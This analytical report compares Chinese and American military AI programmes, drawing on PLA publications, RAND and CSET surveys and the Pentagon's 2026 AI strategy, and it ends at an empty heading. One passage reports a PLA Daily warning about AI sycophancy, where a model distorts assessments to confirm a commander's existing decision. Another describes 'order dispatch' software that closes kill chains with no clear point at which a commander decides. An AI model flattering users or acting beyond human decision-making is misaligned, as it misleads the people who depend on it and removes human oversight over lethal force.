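# Military AI programmes in China and the United States, and what military publications can show about them

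## What are the two programmes, and who writes about them?

China and the United States are both building artificial intelligence into their weapons, the software their commanders use to plan and run battles, and military supply and repair. Leaders in both countries say that AI will decide who has the advantage in a future war. Most of the work is secret, but both militaries publish a great deal, including national strategies, journal articles and calls for bids. Outsiders who want to know how far either programme has got have to start with these publications.

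The Chinese programme belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. PLA writers call the programme intelligentization (智能化). The American programme has no single name. It consists of strategies that the Pentagon issues every few years, most recently in January 2026, and separate projects run by the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services.

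### The PLA's three stages and their deadlines

Intelligentization is the last of three stages in the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, briefly described the stages to a congressional commission. Mechanization is getting modern ships, aircraft and vehicles into service, informatization is connecting them to networks, and intelligentization is adding AI, along with big data, quantum computing and other new technologies. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, explain why the stages come in that order. Modern weapons produce data, and networks collect it. Eventually there is more data than any staff can read in time, and the PLA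 then needs AI to manage it and to automate some of the weapons.

Xi Jinping, who heads both the party and the Central Military Commission, set dates for the PLA's modernization in October 2017, in his report to the party's 19th Congress. The party's Central Committee added the 2027 goal three years later. Together they run:

- 2020: mechanization basically complete, informatization well advanced.
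- 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding: faster "integrated development" of all three stages.
- 2035: modernization of national defence basically complete.
- Mid-century: the PLA fully transformed into "world-class forces".

Stokes reads the 2027 goal as a decision to pursue the three stages at the same time. On that reading, the PLA does not have to finish its networks before it buys AI.

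At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi told the PLA to meet the 2027 goals and to make "decisive progress" on the wider modernization, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also asked it to "gradually build an intelligent military system", as quoted in Varma's *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (2026). Since he said "gradually" a year before the deadline, probably nobody in Beijing expects a fully intelligentized force in 2027. As of December 2025, American officials thought that the PLA was still advancing towards its 2027 goals despite purges of the leadership and investigations across the military and the defence industry, according to Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026).

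The mid-century goal is harder to check because nobody has defined it. "World-class forces" could mean a military that has the best equipment, could beat the United States in a regional war, or could operate anywhere in the world. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* points out that senior party officials may not know which of these they mean. Wang and colleagues describe the goal as matching or exceeding the American military. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the sentence they quote from Xi does not mention the United States.

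*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) found no formal PLA strategy for AI. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) reported that the PLA had not yet defined "intelligentization" either, let alone adopted a plan. Definitions like the one Stokes gave the commission are outsiders' summaries of how Chinese authors use the word.

### Who does the work

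China's high command is the Central Military Commission, and three institutions under it produce much of the writing. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's main centre for research on strategy and doctrine. The National Defense University educates senior officers. The United States also has a National Defense University, and the two are sometimes confused in footnotes. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) trains technical officers and does engineering research, including a good deal of the published work on drones.

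The PLA reorganised in 2024 and 2025, so an author's affiliation in an older article may name a body that no longer exists. In February 2024 Stokes told the commission that the PLA's Strategic Support Force, a service for space, cyber and electronic warfare, appeared to control most of the military's AI resources. Eleven weeks later the PLA dissolved it and founded an Information Support Force to run its networks. In June 2025 a college of NUDT became the new force's engineering university, with majors such as big data and intelligent vision.

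Under a policy Beijing calls military-civil fusion, the state builds links among the PLA, the defence industry, private companies and universities so that technology can pass between them. Kania thought in 2017 that this could give the PLA an advantage in using commercial AI for military purposes. Stokes was more cautious and called the policy's scope ambiguous in practice.

In the United States, the Pentagon's first central AI office was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Congress and the center's director asked RAND to assess whether the department was ready to use AI at scale, and RAND published its findings in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*. In 2022 the Pentagon folded the center into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The services also have their own AI offices. In *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*,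 Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025) advise the Air Force department's data and AI office. Their advice includes a plan to keep human analysts from losing their skills once software does more of the work. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies for early, risky research. The war colleges, where the services educate mid-career and senior officers, also employ scholars who publish widely.

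### Four terms that both sides use

A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a patrol aircraft's radar detects a ship, and an analyst identifies it as a destroyer rather than a tanker. A crew tracks the ship while a commander chooses a missile battery. The battery fires, and a drone assesses the damage. Wang and colleagues found Chinese research on AI for nearly every step.

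The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how people make decisions in combat. A pilot completes the loop once when they see a dot, work out that it is an enemy fighter turning in, decide to break left, and do so. The side that completes the loop faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District, whom Wang and colleagues cite, expects intelligent systems to shorten the loop.

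A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses information and proposes options to a commander. In January 2025, two officers of an air defence brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command described one called "order dispatch". Headquarters issues a live list of targets without saying which weapon should hit which. The software estimates what each available weapon could do to each target, assigns the strike tasks and connects the units that will fire. The officers say it does all this "autonomously", through to closing the kill chain. Their description includes no obvious point at which a commander chooses, so software called "decision support" can end up making the decisions.

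A swarm is a group of unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another without a separate person steering each one. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing swarm software on real aircraft. According to the broadcast, one operator could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up the work of watching several targets at once.

### Five kinds of published source

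*Official strategy and doctrine* set out what an institution has committed itself to. Examples include Xi's 2017 report and the Pentagon's AI strategy. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), on China's military, also belongs here, but it states what the Pentagon believes about the PLA, so it is only indirect evidence about the PLA itself. Official texts are the best source for priorities and dates, but they give little detail, and leaders also write them for other reasons. The Asan Forum gives the example of tough language on Taiwan, which may be meant partly for nationalists at home.

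In professional journals of opinion, officers and scholars argue in their own names. American authors often say so explicitly. Erickson (2025), for example, begins *The Pentagon's New China Report*, an article for a news site, with a disclaimer that the views are his alone and not those of the Naval War College, the Navy or any other part of the government. Such writing is valuable because people can be frank. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 to set out what Chinese defence experts thought was holding their own side back. However, The Asan Forum notes that a foreign reader can struggle to tell well-informed experts from merely prolific ones.

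Technical journals cover engineering problems, such as how to recognise what mode an enemy radar is in, how to spot a small object from a drone, and how to divide targets within a swarm. Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 of these journals. Some have obviously military titles, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Armamentarii*. Others, such as *Acta Automatica Sinica*, belong to China's general AI research community but publish many PLA authors, so a journal's title doesn't reliably show whether its contents are military. Readers can learn from these journals which problems researchers are working on, and can infer which remain unsolved. For example, Wang and colleagues take the many articles on communication between drones as a sign that communication is still a difficulty.

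The PLA's service newspaper is *PLA Daily*, which is written for the whole force. Between January 2024 and July 2025 it ran one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains, by authors from combat brigades as well as academies, and civilian outlets such as Xinhua reprinted many of them. Two theory essays from autumn 2026 illustrate its coverage. *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (PLA Daily, 2026) is about using intelligent technology to turn military theory into practice. *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (PLA Daily, 2026) is about where military intelligentization is heading, and opens with Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in warfare, often against the will of commanders. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) uses the newspaper as a record of the official line over several years, which is its best use. The newspaper is a weaker guide to problems, because editors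 may leave out what the party would find awkward.

Purchase notices include requests for proposals, in which a military describes something it wants and invites bids, and the contracts that follow. Stokes cites an analysis of 343 PLA equipment contracts that sorted the AI purchases into seven areas, including autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and automated target recognition. Notices can also reveal more than the buyer intended. Two American researchers, John Costello and Joe McReynolds, worked out much of the Strategic Support Force's internal structure from bidding and tender documents.

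### Aims, research, fielding and performance

A reader may want to learn what a military wants, what it is researching, what it has fielded, and how well that would work in a war. The answers to these four questions can differ widely, as they do for swarms.

In October 2022 Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and General Zeng has written of cheap drones that divide tasks among themselves and overwhelm a defence by numbers. The aim is clear, but a leader can announce an aim years before anyone has a plan for it. According to the Asan Forum's account of how party goals work, each bureaucracy adapts the general guidance to its own constraints, and precise goals for distant dates may not exist yet.

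There is a lot of research on swarms, covering route planning, formation flying and target allocation, and the NUDT tests tried some of it in flight. Fielding a system also takes factories, money, instructors and spare parts, because ordinary units must have it, be trained on it and be able to use it. In their review of publications up to July 2025, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of AI for coordinating groups of machines or speeding up the OODA loop, and no concrete application. In two other areas, logistics and search and rescue, counting papers would have given the wrong idea of whether AI was in use. Studies of weapons far outnumbered studies of logistics, but they found reports from several regions of units already using AI to manage stores. News coverage also described AI and drones being used for search and patrol, although they found little academic writing on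 search and rescue.

Fielding is hard to observe directly, particularly for software. Stokes notes that a satellite can photograph a drone but not a planning program, and in early 2024 he found little open information on specific AI systems in PLA service. Displays do not settle the question either. Liang (2026), in *PLA to mark 99th anniversary with equipment leap, combat readiness*, describes a promotional documentary in which packs of robotic "wolves" carrying rocket launchers storm a beach. The footage shows that the robots exist and can cross sand in a filmed display, but a viewer cannot tell whether any brigade has them as standard equipment.

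Combat performance is the hardest thing to judge from these publications. Journal articles and films don't show how a system copes when an enemy jams radio links, plants decoys and changes tactics. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is very little combat record to check its systems against. Even in Ukraine, where both sides have had strong reasons to try swarms, Wang and colleagues note that people still operate most drones by hand and that the drones do not coordinate with one another. Burdette writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that researchers are only beginning to understand how AI will change fighting.

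Inferring a military's aims from its equipment is no safer. The Chinese navy has built up forces for long-range missions, the air force has bought bombers that can fly far out over water, and the army has stressed its role in any Taiwan campaign. The Asan Forum suggests that at least part of this comes from the three services competing for the same budget, though an outsider could see it as a single plan.

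## What do Chinese military writers want from AI, and what do they say stands in the way?

Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics have published thousands of articles on military AI, most of them in Chinese. Foreigners know this literature mainly through surveys, in which a researcher reads a batch of articles and reports what the authors hope for and worry about. Four surveys cover the years from 2016 to mid-2025.

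The earliest survey is Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), written for CSET. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), also from CSET, draws on China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's main database of academic journals and theses. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed a year of theory articles in *PLA Daily*. The newest is the RAND study that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026.

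| Survey | Texts | Years of the texts | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk, CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | Work by officers, defence engineers and academics on AI and future weapons |
| Bresnick, CSET | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles | 2020–2022 | Keyword search of CNKI, then a full reading |
| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles, 132 of them on AI | 2023 | Every article on military theory in *PLA Daily* |
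| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles | January 2024 – July 2025 | 16 journals, plus keyword searches of military news |

Wang and colleagues built their list of journals gradually by adding titles in which PLA researchers often published on AI. They also went through everything by the faculty of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science. It is a little unclear whether their "more than 100" articles include news articles, because they describe the total both ways. Many of the journals don't put full texts online, so Wang and colleagues had only abstracts for some articles. The articles were also too new for citation counts to show which ones mattered. The survey is therefore a good guide to what people are working on, but it can't tell readers much about the quality of that work.

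### Weapons, networks and warehouses

Wang and colleagues sort the research on weapons and kill chains into four areas: AI at each step of the kill chain, information from several domains (land, sea, air, space, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum), many machines working together, and data transmission.

The work on single steps of the kill chain includes spotting radar jamming, sharpening underwater images and planning missile trajectories. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University tried to predict what an unmanned aircraft is about to do. It might be there to watch, to attack or to act as a decoy, and a defender who can't tell which may waste a good missile. (This paper dates from 2022, so Wang and colleagues did not keep strictly to their 19 months.)

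Combining information is meant to give commanders the whole picture, which they lack while each domain's intelligence systems work in isolation. Ding Haibin and Cui Jun proposed a modest project, a platform that brings together equipment test data from different sources so that more people can use it. An AI that draws on every service's sensors would need a lot of this ordinary database work.

Hou Peng and colleagues developed a way to assign drones in a swarm to ground targets according to damage assessments. Others study "event-triggered" formation flying, in which drones adjust their positions only after a significant change, instead of at fixed intervals, which reduces radio traffic. The papers cover area defence, air combat, strikes on several targets and search. Wang and colleagues infer from this range that the PLA expects battles between swarms to become normal. That may be right,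 but dividing tasks among drones is also a popular academic problem in other countries, and researchers can study it without holding any view about future war.

All of this needs data links. Zhou Xiaoli of NUDT calls the battlefield network "the foundation for constructing the kill chain". One group of researchers looked for ways to cut the delay in getting data from sensors and from small computers at the edge of a network. Others worked on bandwidth and on coping with broken connections. Wang and colleagues noticed that most public PLA discussion leaves out these problems, although engineering journals often cover them.

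In logistics, Tang Xueqin and colleagues, at the engineering university of the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, argue that supply is a bottleneck for fast, large-scale strikes. They propose humanoid robots that would carry supplies into dangerous places, repair equipment in the field and bring 3D printers to make spare parts. They admit that energy supply, movement control and the reliability of the algorithms are obstacles. Wang and colleagues think that humanoid robots, if the PLA gets them to work, could make up for its lack of a professional maintenance force. Other proposals are much closer to what companies already do, such as predicting how much fuel aircraft will need or when a bearing will wear out.

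### "Order dispatch"

In January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang, the two air defence officers, described a targeting model called "order dispatch". Their description is the most specific account of what the PLA might want from AI. Delivery and ride-hailing companies use the same Chinese terms for a customer's order (订单) and for assigning it to a driver (派单).

An article in *PLA Daily* (2021) describes the older way of making a precision strike, in which the force finds and identifies a target, tracks it, fires, and assesses the result. The author expected AI to improve reconnaissance, command and firepower, but kept the steps in the same order. Gao and Chen propose that headquarters keep a live list of targets and let software match each one with a weapon.

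Suppose a radar station goes on the list. A planner using the older method might have assigned it to a particular missile battery the night before, and if the enemy destroys the battery, somebody has to change the plan. Under order dispatch, no target depends on a particular battery. The software might compare a rocket launcher, a ship and an armed drone, and choose the drone because it is closest and the rockets are better kept for a harder target. It would then assign the task to the drone's unit, connect that unit with any others taking part, and track the strike to its result.

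The method would make a force faster and harder to disrupt. But the software has to track where every weapon is, whether it works and how much ammunition it has left, across units that may belong to different services, while the enemy is jamming the network links. Engineers are still writing papers about these problems. Wang and colleagues add that, judging by the systems of late 2025, AI was well suited to finding and classifying targets but not to the harder decisions about whether and how to strike them.

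At least one company sells something similar. Norinco, a large state-owned arms manufacturer, makes an Intelligent Precision Strike System, which sent out drones during a PLA exercise. Singer and Graham (2025) write in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* that the system used the drones' data to model the battlefield, track targets, plan strikes, pass firing information to the shooters and carry out follow-up strikes.

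Gao and Chen's description has no obvious point at which a commander chooses, so it is hard to reconcile with the official position that people make the final decision. Order dispatch could be consistent with that position if a commander decides what goes on the target list and can stop a strike. Lim searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for certain phrases. Articles that explicitly left the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so there was about one article affirming the commander's role for every 21 on AI in 2018, and one for every 16 in 2025.

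### How the aims changed

The Chinese military writers Fedasiuk read, writing between 2016 and 2020, mainly expected AI to help find, track and hit targets through smarter munitions, drones, and software for intelligence and surveillance. They were also preoccupied with the United States. Many thought American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences or leave China less time to respond to an attack, and they often mentioned the AGM-158C Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise concluded that the Chinese military believed it was losing the competition.

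Fedasiuk thought these authors overestimated American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. He compared their fears to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had more missiles. The 2021 *PLA Daily* article on precision strike has a small example. It says American forces found Osama bin Laden through big-data analysis, but the usual account is that the CIA spent years tracing his courier.

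By 2023, the most common subject was decision-making. Of the 132 articles on AI in Takagi's sample from that year, 40 dealt with military decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with "cognitive domain operations" (influencing what people believe and feel) and 10 with battlefield awareness. ChatGPT had come out at the end of 2022, and PLA theorists were already proposing uses for it, from summarising open sources to writing disinformation.

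Some of the writers expect AI to take on more military decision-making in three phases. In the first, a language model trained on a large collection of historical wars helps people decide. For example, a commander planning an attack could ask it for similar cases. In the second, the commander gives general guidance and the model drafts the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan or the whole operational plan. In the third, AI works throughout planning and fighting, and dominates the decisions.

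The writers who expected the last phase had two main arguments. The first was that AI already beat 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, so it would probably overtake most commanders too. This is weak evidence, because an exam has an answer key and nobody is trying to deceive the candidate. The second was that AI could learn to fight future wars without studying past ones, just as the Go program AlphaZero learned only from games against itself and then beat AlphaGo, which had learned partly from games between people. But AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules of Go are completely known and a computer can follow them exactly, whereas nobody has a simulator of war that is anywhere near as accurate.

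Other authors in the same newspaper were sceptical. They wrote that a language model predicts the next word and does not understand its own errors, that military data is mostly unlabelled, and that people would remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. According to Takagi, the PLA is betting on AI despite the long list of problems in its own newspaper because its theorists expect AI to change war so much that many of them will disappear. One theorist compares these problems to the manure that 300,000 horses left on London's streets in the early twentieth century. The city never solved that problem, because cars replaced the horses. One could use this analogy to defend almost any new technology against almost any objection.

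Takagi concludes that the PLA is deeply aware of AI's limits and even knows that it may be overestimating the technology. His evidence for this is a little thin. He shows that editors publish both enthusiasts and sceptics, but not which of them persuade the people who set budgets. He also says mistakenly that the 2017 party congress did not mention intelligentization. Bresnick cites Xi's speech there, which called for it.

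The journals of 2024 and 2025 look more practical again, with papers on formations, bandwidth and damage assessment. Some of the PLA's apparent shift in interest, from better sensors to machine commanders and then to connecting everything, probably comes from the samples. Fedasiuk picked articles about weapons. Takagi read theorists in a newspaper, and theorists like to write about command. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on engineering journals, where engineers write about problems they can solve in a few pages. The arrival of language models is the clearest real change, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2019.

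Chinese military writers may also have changed their tone about the United States. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at NUDT, described the aim of intelligentization as creating a new "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. Fu was stating an ambition, not claiming that China was ahead, but the tone is very different from the mood Dahm described in 2020.

### What gets in the way

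Bresnick's survey is the most detailed account of the obstacles Chinese experts see. He told Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that he kept hearing that China cared less than the United States about AI's risks. Nobody could give him a good reason to believe this, and he spent about six months reading what Chinese experts had written.

He searched for titles or abstracts that combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and discarded the irrelevant results. Of the 59 articles on obstacles, people in the PLA or its academies wrote 20, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 came from a ministry, companies without clear defence links, or authors with no stated affiliation. Over three-quarters of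 the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead. Writers from a Tsinghua University laboratory said China's military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, though Bresnick suspects they were exaggerating.

All four surveys report complaints about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Others said that the PLA does not keep track of what data it has, so units and suppliers can't find it. The PLA has no recent war to draw on, so it takes some of its data from exercises, which are smaller and less intense than combat. Even a war would not fully solve the problem, because a program that learns to recognise tanks needs many images that somebody has correctly labelled as tanks.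 In battle, smoke and enemy decoys mean that people may not know what a sensor recorded.

The writers Bresnick studied suggest several ways round the shortage of data. Researchers can train a system on a similar problem for which there is more data and then adapt it (transfer learning). They can also generate data by simulation, feed in the knowledge of human experts, or hire commercial firms to process the data the PLA already has. A few years later, Wang and colleagues found much the same complaint, especially about underwater operations and air combat, and much the same remedies. Some of the writers Bresnick studied acknowledge that simulation is limited because a future battle probably won't resemble the simulated one.

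Chinese writers worry about the quality of the country's *sensors*. A vice chairman of the China Sensors and IoT Industry Alliance wrote that Chinese companies make many kinds of sensors, but that these are technically well behind the best foreign ones. Others said that the PLA had trouble telling warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters and that its underwater sensors were not good enough. Some recommended using very large numbers of ordinary sensors to make up for the lack of excellent ones.

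*Communications* have to carry ever more data, above all video from drones. Writers described old and fragile data links, drones that lose contact with their ground stations when jammed, and satellite connections with long delays. For underwater vehicles, long-range data links are difficult or impossible. Drones in a swarm all have to keep sharing information with one another, which is harder than maintaining a single link between a drone and its pilot. Many writers hoped that 5G and networks that reorganise themselves would help. Some preferred to make the vehicles more autonomous so that they would need less contact.

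The PLA also had not worked out how to test military AI. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, the tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and China lacked standards for them. Testing each part separately isn't enough either, because a drone that works well alone may fail in a swarm. The lack of common standards affected development too. One author wrote that military systems were being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions", which makes them hard to connect later.

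All of these problems make AI harder to trust. Authors wrote that machine learning systems cannot explain their recommendations, behave unpredictably outside their training data, and give wrong answers when an enemy feeds them carefully altered inputs. They worried that soldiers would either refuse to use such systems or rely on them too much. Some feared that a machine's mistake could start or escalate a war, so the claim Bresnick had kept hearing, that China cares less about the risks, was at least too simple. His search terms would have overrepresented these worries, though, because a search for "strategic stability" finds authors who are already thinking about escalation.

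Bresnick notes that the American military has many of the same difficulties, particularly with trust, cybersecurity and data management. He thinks combat data, sensors, standards and testing may be bigger problems for China.

### Officers who have to use it

Wang and colleagues give more attention than Bresnick does to the people who will use the systems. Bresnick came across concerns about the workforce but left them out to concentrate on technology. In 2020, Fedasiuk had already listed poor technical literacy as an obstacle.

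Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that an AI model cannot take responsibility, so its users must know what to ask, understand what it can't do, and settle who is accountable. Other writers want a standard set of AI courses and a library of teaching cases on working with machines. One group suggests lending PLA personnel to large national construction projects that use AI to gain experience. Some writers also propose adapting the software to the officer, for example by showing how uncertain a recommendation is.

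The PLA worried about its officers' judgement long before it worried about their AI skills. Since 2015 its media have used the phrase "five incapables" (五个不会). Blasko (2019), in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, explains that it refers to "some" commanders who cannot:

- judge a situation;
- understand what higher authorities intend;
- make operational decisions;
- deploy troops;
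- deal with unexpected events.

The phrase had appeared in 163 *PLA Daily* articles by the end of 2018, according to Blasko's *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). It is one of several related slogans. Another, the "two inabilities", refers to the claims that the PLA is not good enough at fighting a modern war and that its officers are not good enough at commanding one.

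None of this was originally about AI, but it affects what AI might do for the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest watching whether the PLA uses advanced AI to make up for weak commanders. A system that assesses the situation, drafts orders and moves units would cover several of the five points. But the same commanders would still have to notice when the system is wrong, and an officer who struggles to judge a battle will probably also struggle to judge its assessment.

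Lim also sees the turn to AI as Xi's answer to commanders he does not trust. In January 2026 China announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim points out that the PLA is calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while it is running out of them. But his counts of phrases in a newspaper are not evidence of Xi's motives, and the PLA had been pursuing military AI for years before these investigations.

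### Errors made by the machine

Some of the worries about AI itself date back to at least May 2020, when a contributor to *PLA Daily* (2020) warned that countries might rush unreliable systems into service because none dares to fall behind, which he compared to a prisoner's dilemma. He also warned that enemies might poison the data and that faster decisions might tempt one side to strike first. The articles from 2023 that Takagi read repeat most of these concerns.

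Language models brought new concerns. In March 2025 *PLA Daily* carried an article on "AI hallucinations", the false statements that these models present as fact. Other writers in Wang and colleagues' survey describe "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only the system's explanations and stops looking for others. Some worry about mistakes that no person would make, because people don't think to check for them. Another concern is that an enemy could feed false signals, maps and videos to the PLA's systems.

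In June 2026 the newspaper published an article on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are plainly wrong. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the article blamed the way developers train models on human feedback. Its author warned that a model could confirm a decision a commander had already made, by distorting the assessment and ignoring the alternatives. This is a practical worry, because staff officers who flatter their commanders are already a familiar problem and software could spread it to every headquarters.

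The tone of such articles has stayed cautious. In 2024 two authors wrote that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. An article in *PLA Daily* in November 2026 similarly said that AI had made the battlefield more transparent but had not eliminated uncertainty, which was now present in every link of the chain of command but harder to see. The newspaper still promotes the technology. Its article *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026), on using AI to make training more realistic, opens with a fighter pilot who finishes a difficult manoeuvre in a simulator and immediately sees his flight data and a tactical assessment on the screen.

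### How far to believe the complaints

On the face of it, criticism of one's own side is more believable than praise. An author at a PLA academy gains little by telling readers that the navy keeps records on paper, and open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. These texts are also written for Chinese readers. Blasko describes the slogans as the PLA talking to itself, and notes that they are absent from the defence white papers that Beijing writes for foreigners and rare in its English-language media. He does not think they are a trick to make the PLA look weak. The Pentagon took a similar view in its 2023 report on China's military, writing that the self-assessments "represent genuine anxieties" among the leadership, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

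But some authors do have something to gain. The vice chairman who found Chinese sensors inferior then asked for an industrial policy that would fund companies in his own industry. In 2016 the deputy political commissar of the navy's South Sea Fleet said the navy had technological weaknesses and needed "the government's determination and investment" or it would lag behind others. An engineer who works on data links has a reason to describe data links as the bottleneck, and more than a quarter of Bresnick's 59 articles came from the defence industry. The complaints may still be true, since people also ask for money to fix real problems, but how often authors complain about a problem is a poor measure of how serious it is.

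Chinese military writers may also list problems with AI because convention calls for it. Zhang (2024), in *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, tells Chinese sailors to reject both "contemptuous" and "omnipotent" theories of AI. His article, part of a series in the navy's newspaper meant to teach them about intelligent warfare, sets out what AI can do and then what it can't. He writes, for example, that AI can disrupt the form of war but cannot change its essence. Blasko connects the general habit of pairing good news with bad to the Hegelian thinking that party members learn, in which a success is the thesis, a problem is the antithesis and progress comes from combining them. An author trained in that tradition will include some problems whatever they think of the technology. Technical papers, also by convention, open with the claim that existing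 methods are inadequate.

Once "discovering problems" became a priority for commanders, some PLA units began to find fault with themselves for show, often citing the same faults as in earlier training. By early 2015 the military press was calling this the "problem show" (问题秀) and publishing articles against it.

Bresnick's method may make the PLA look a little worse than the Chinese writers he studied intended. Because criticism is risky for them, he counted their recommendations as evidence of shortcomings. If a writer said China should develop better standards for testing missiles, Bresnick inferred that the present ones were inadequate. That is often a fair reading, but people also recommend improvements to things that work. He notes that some of the writers had no access to secret work, and that those who did would be unlikely to discuss it in public.

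The most credible complaints are specific ones that the author could not easily have copied from a slogan. After losing a training exercise in 2018, the commander of a battalion with China's newest tanks explained that his unit had studied only what older tanks could do. His explanation is more informative than a general statement that officers lack the skills for modern war. The remark from Dalian about paper records is similarly specific.

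It also helps to see whether the PLA acts on a complaint. Blasko and Gunnell, in *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, call the PLA's reports of weakness subjective and recommend comparing them with what it does and refrains from doing. In 2016 the PLA designed 17 large exercises specifically to deal with the "five incapables", and in the summer of 2018 all four services held training for senior leaders on the same problems. Spending that much time on them suggests that the PLA believes these weaknesses are real.

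Chinese military writers' complaints may be out of date, even if they were honest when written. The Pentagon expected the PLA's public list of shortcomings to "guide and accelerate" its modernization. The oldest of the articles on data links that Bresnick read is now more than six years old. The PLA may have fixed some of those links since then, and the engineers who fixed them may not have been free to publish that fact.

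## What do American military publications and official documents reveal?

The main public statement of American plans for military AI is a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, signed on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) issued it as its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. (President Trump gave the Department of Defense that name by executive order in 2025, but only Congress can change the legal one.)

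Hegseth orders the military to become "AI-first". He wants units to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first wrote them, not just add AI to what they already do. He describes the change as a race, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly how reliably a system does what people intend. An officer who wrote that sentence in a journal would only be giving an opinion, but Hegseth was telling the people who approve new systems that he would rather they risk imperfect alignment than delay.

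Much of the memorandum consists of orders with dates:

- Within 30 days, every service, combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or field) and defence agency had to name at least three AI projects to speed up.
- Within 60 days, they had to submit plans for hiring and training AI staff.
- Within 90 days, the Chief Digital and AI Office had to write benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models.
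- Within 180 days, every new contract for AI services had to permit "any lawful use".

Hegseth also wants troops to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and he lists testing and certification among the "blockers" it should address. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

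Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to show everyone else how fast to move. Several of them involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks without instructions at each step.

| Project | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain |
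| Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-based simulation, so that American forces stay ahead of enemies who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| GenAI.mil | Give leading commercial models to all three million military and civilian staff, at every level of classification |
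| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work quickly and securely |

Some of these projects are much easier to check than others. An outsider could in principle count how many of the three million people use GenAI.mil, but it is hard to define failure for Project Grant. Hegseth promised "measurable outcomes" and left the choice of measures to the Chief Digital and AI Office. Each project reports monthly to two senior officials, but the memorandum does not require anyone to inform the public.

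### Progress since January

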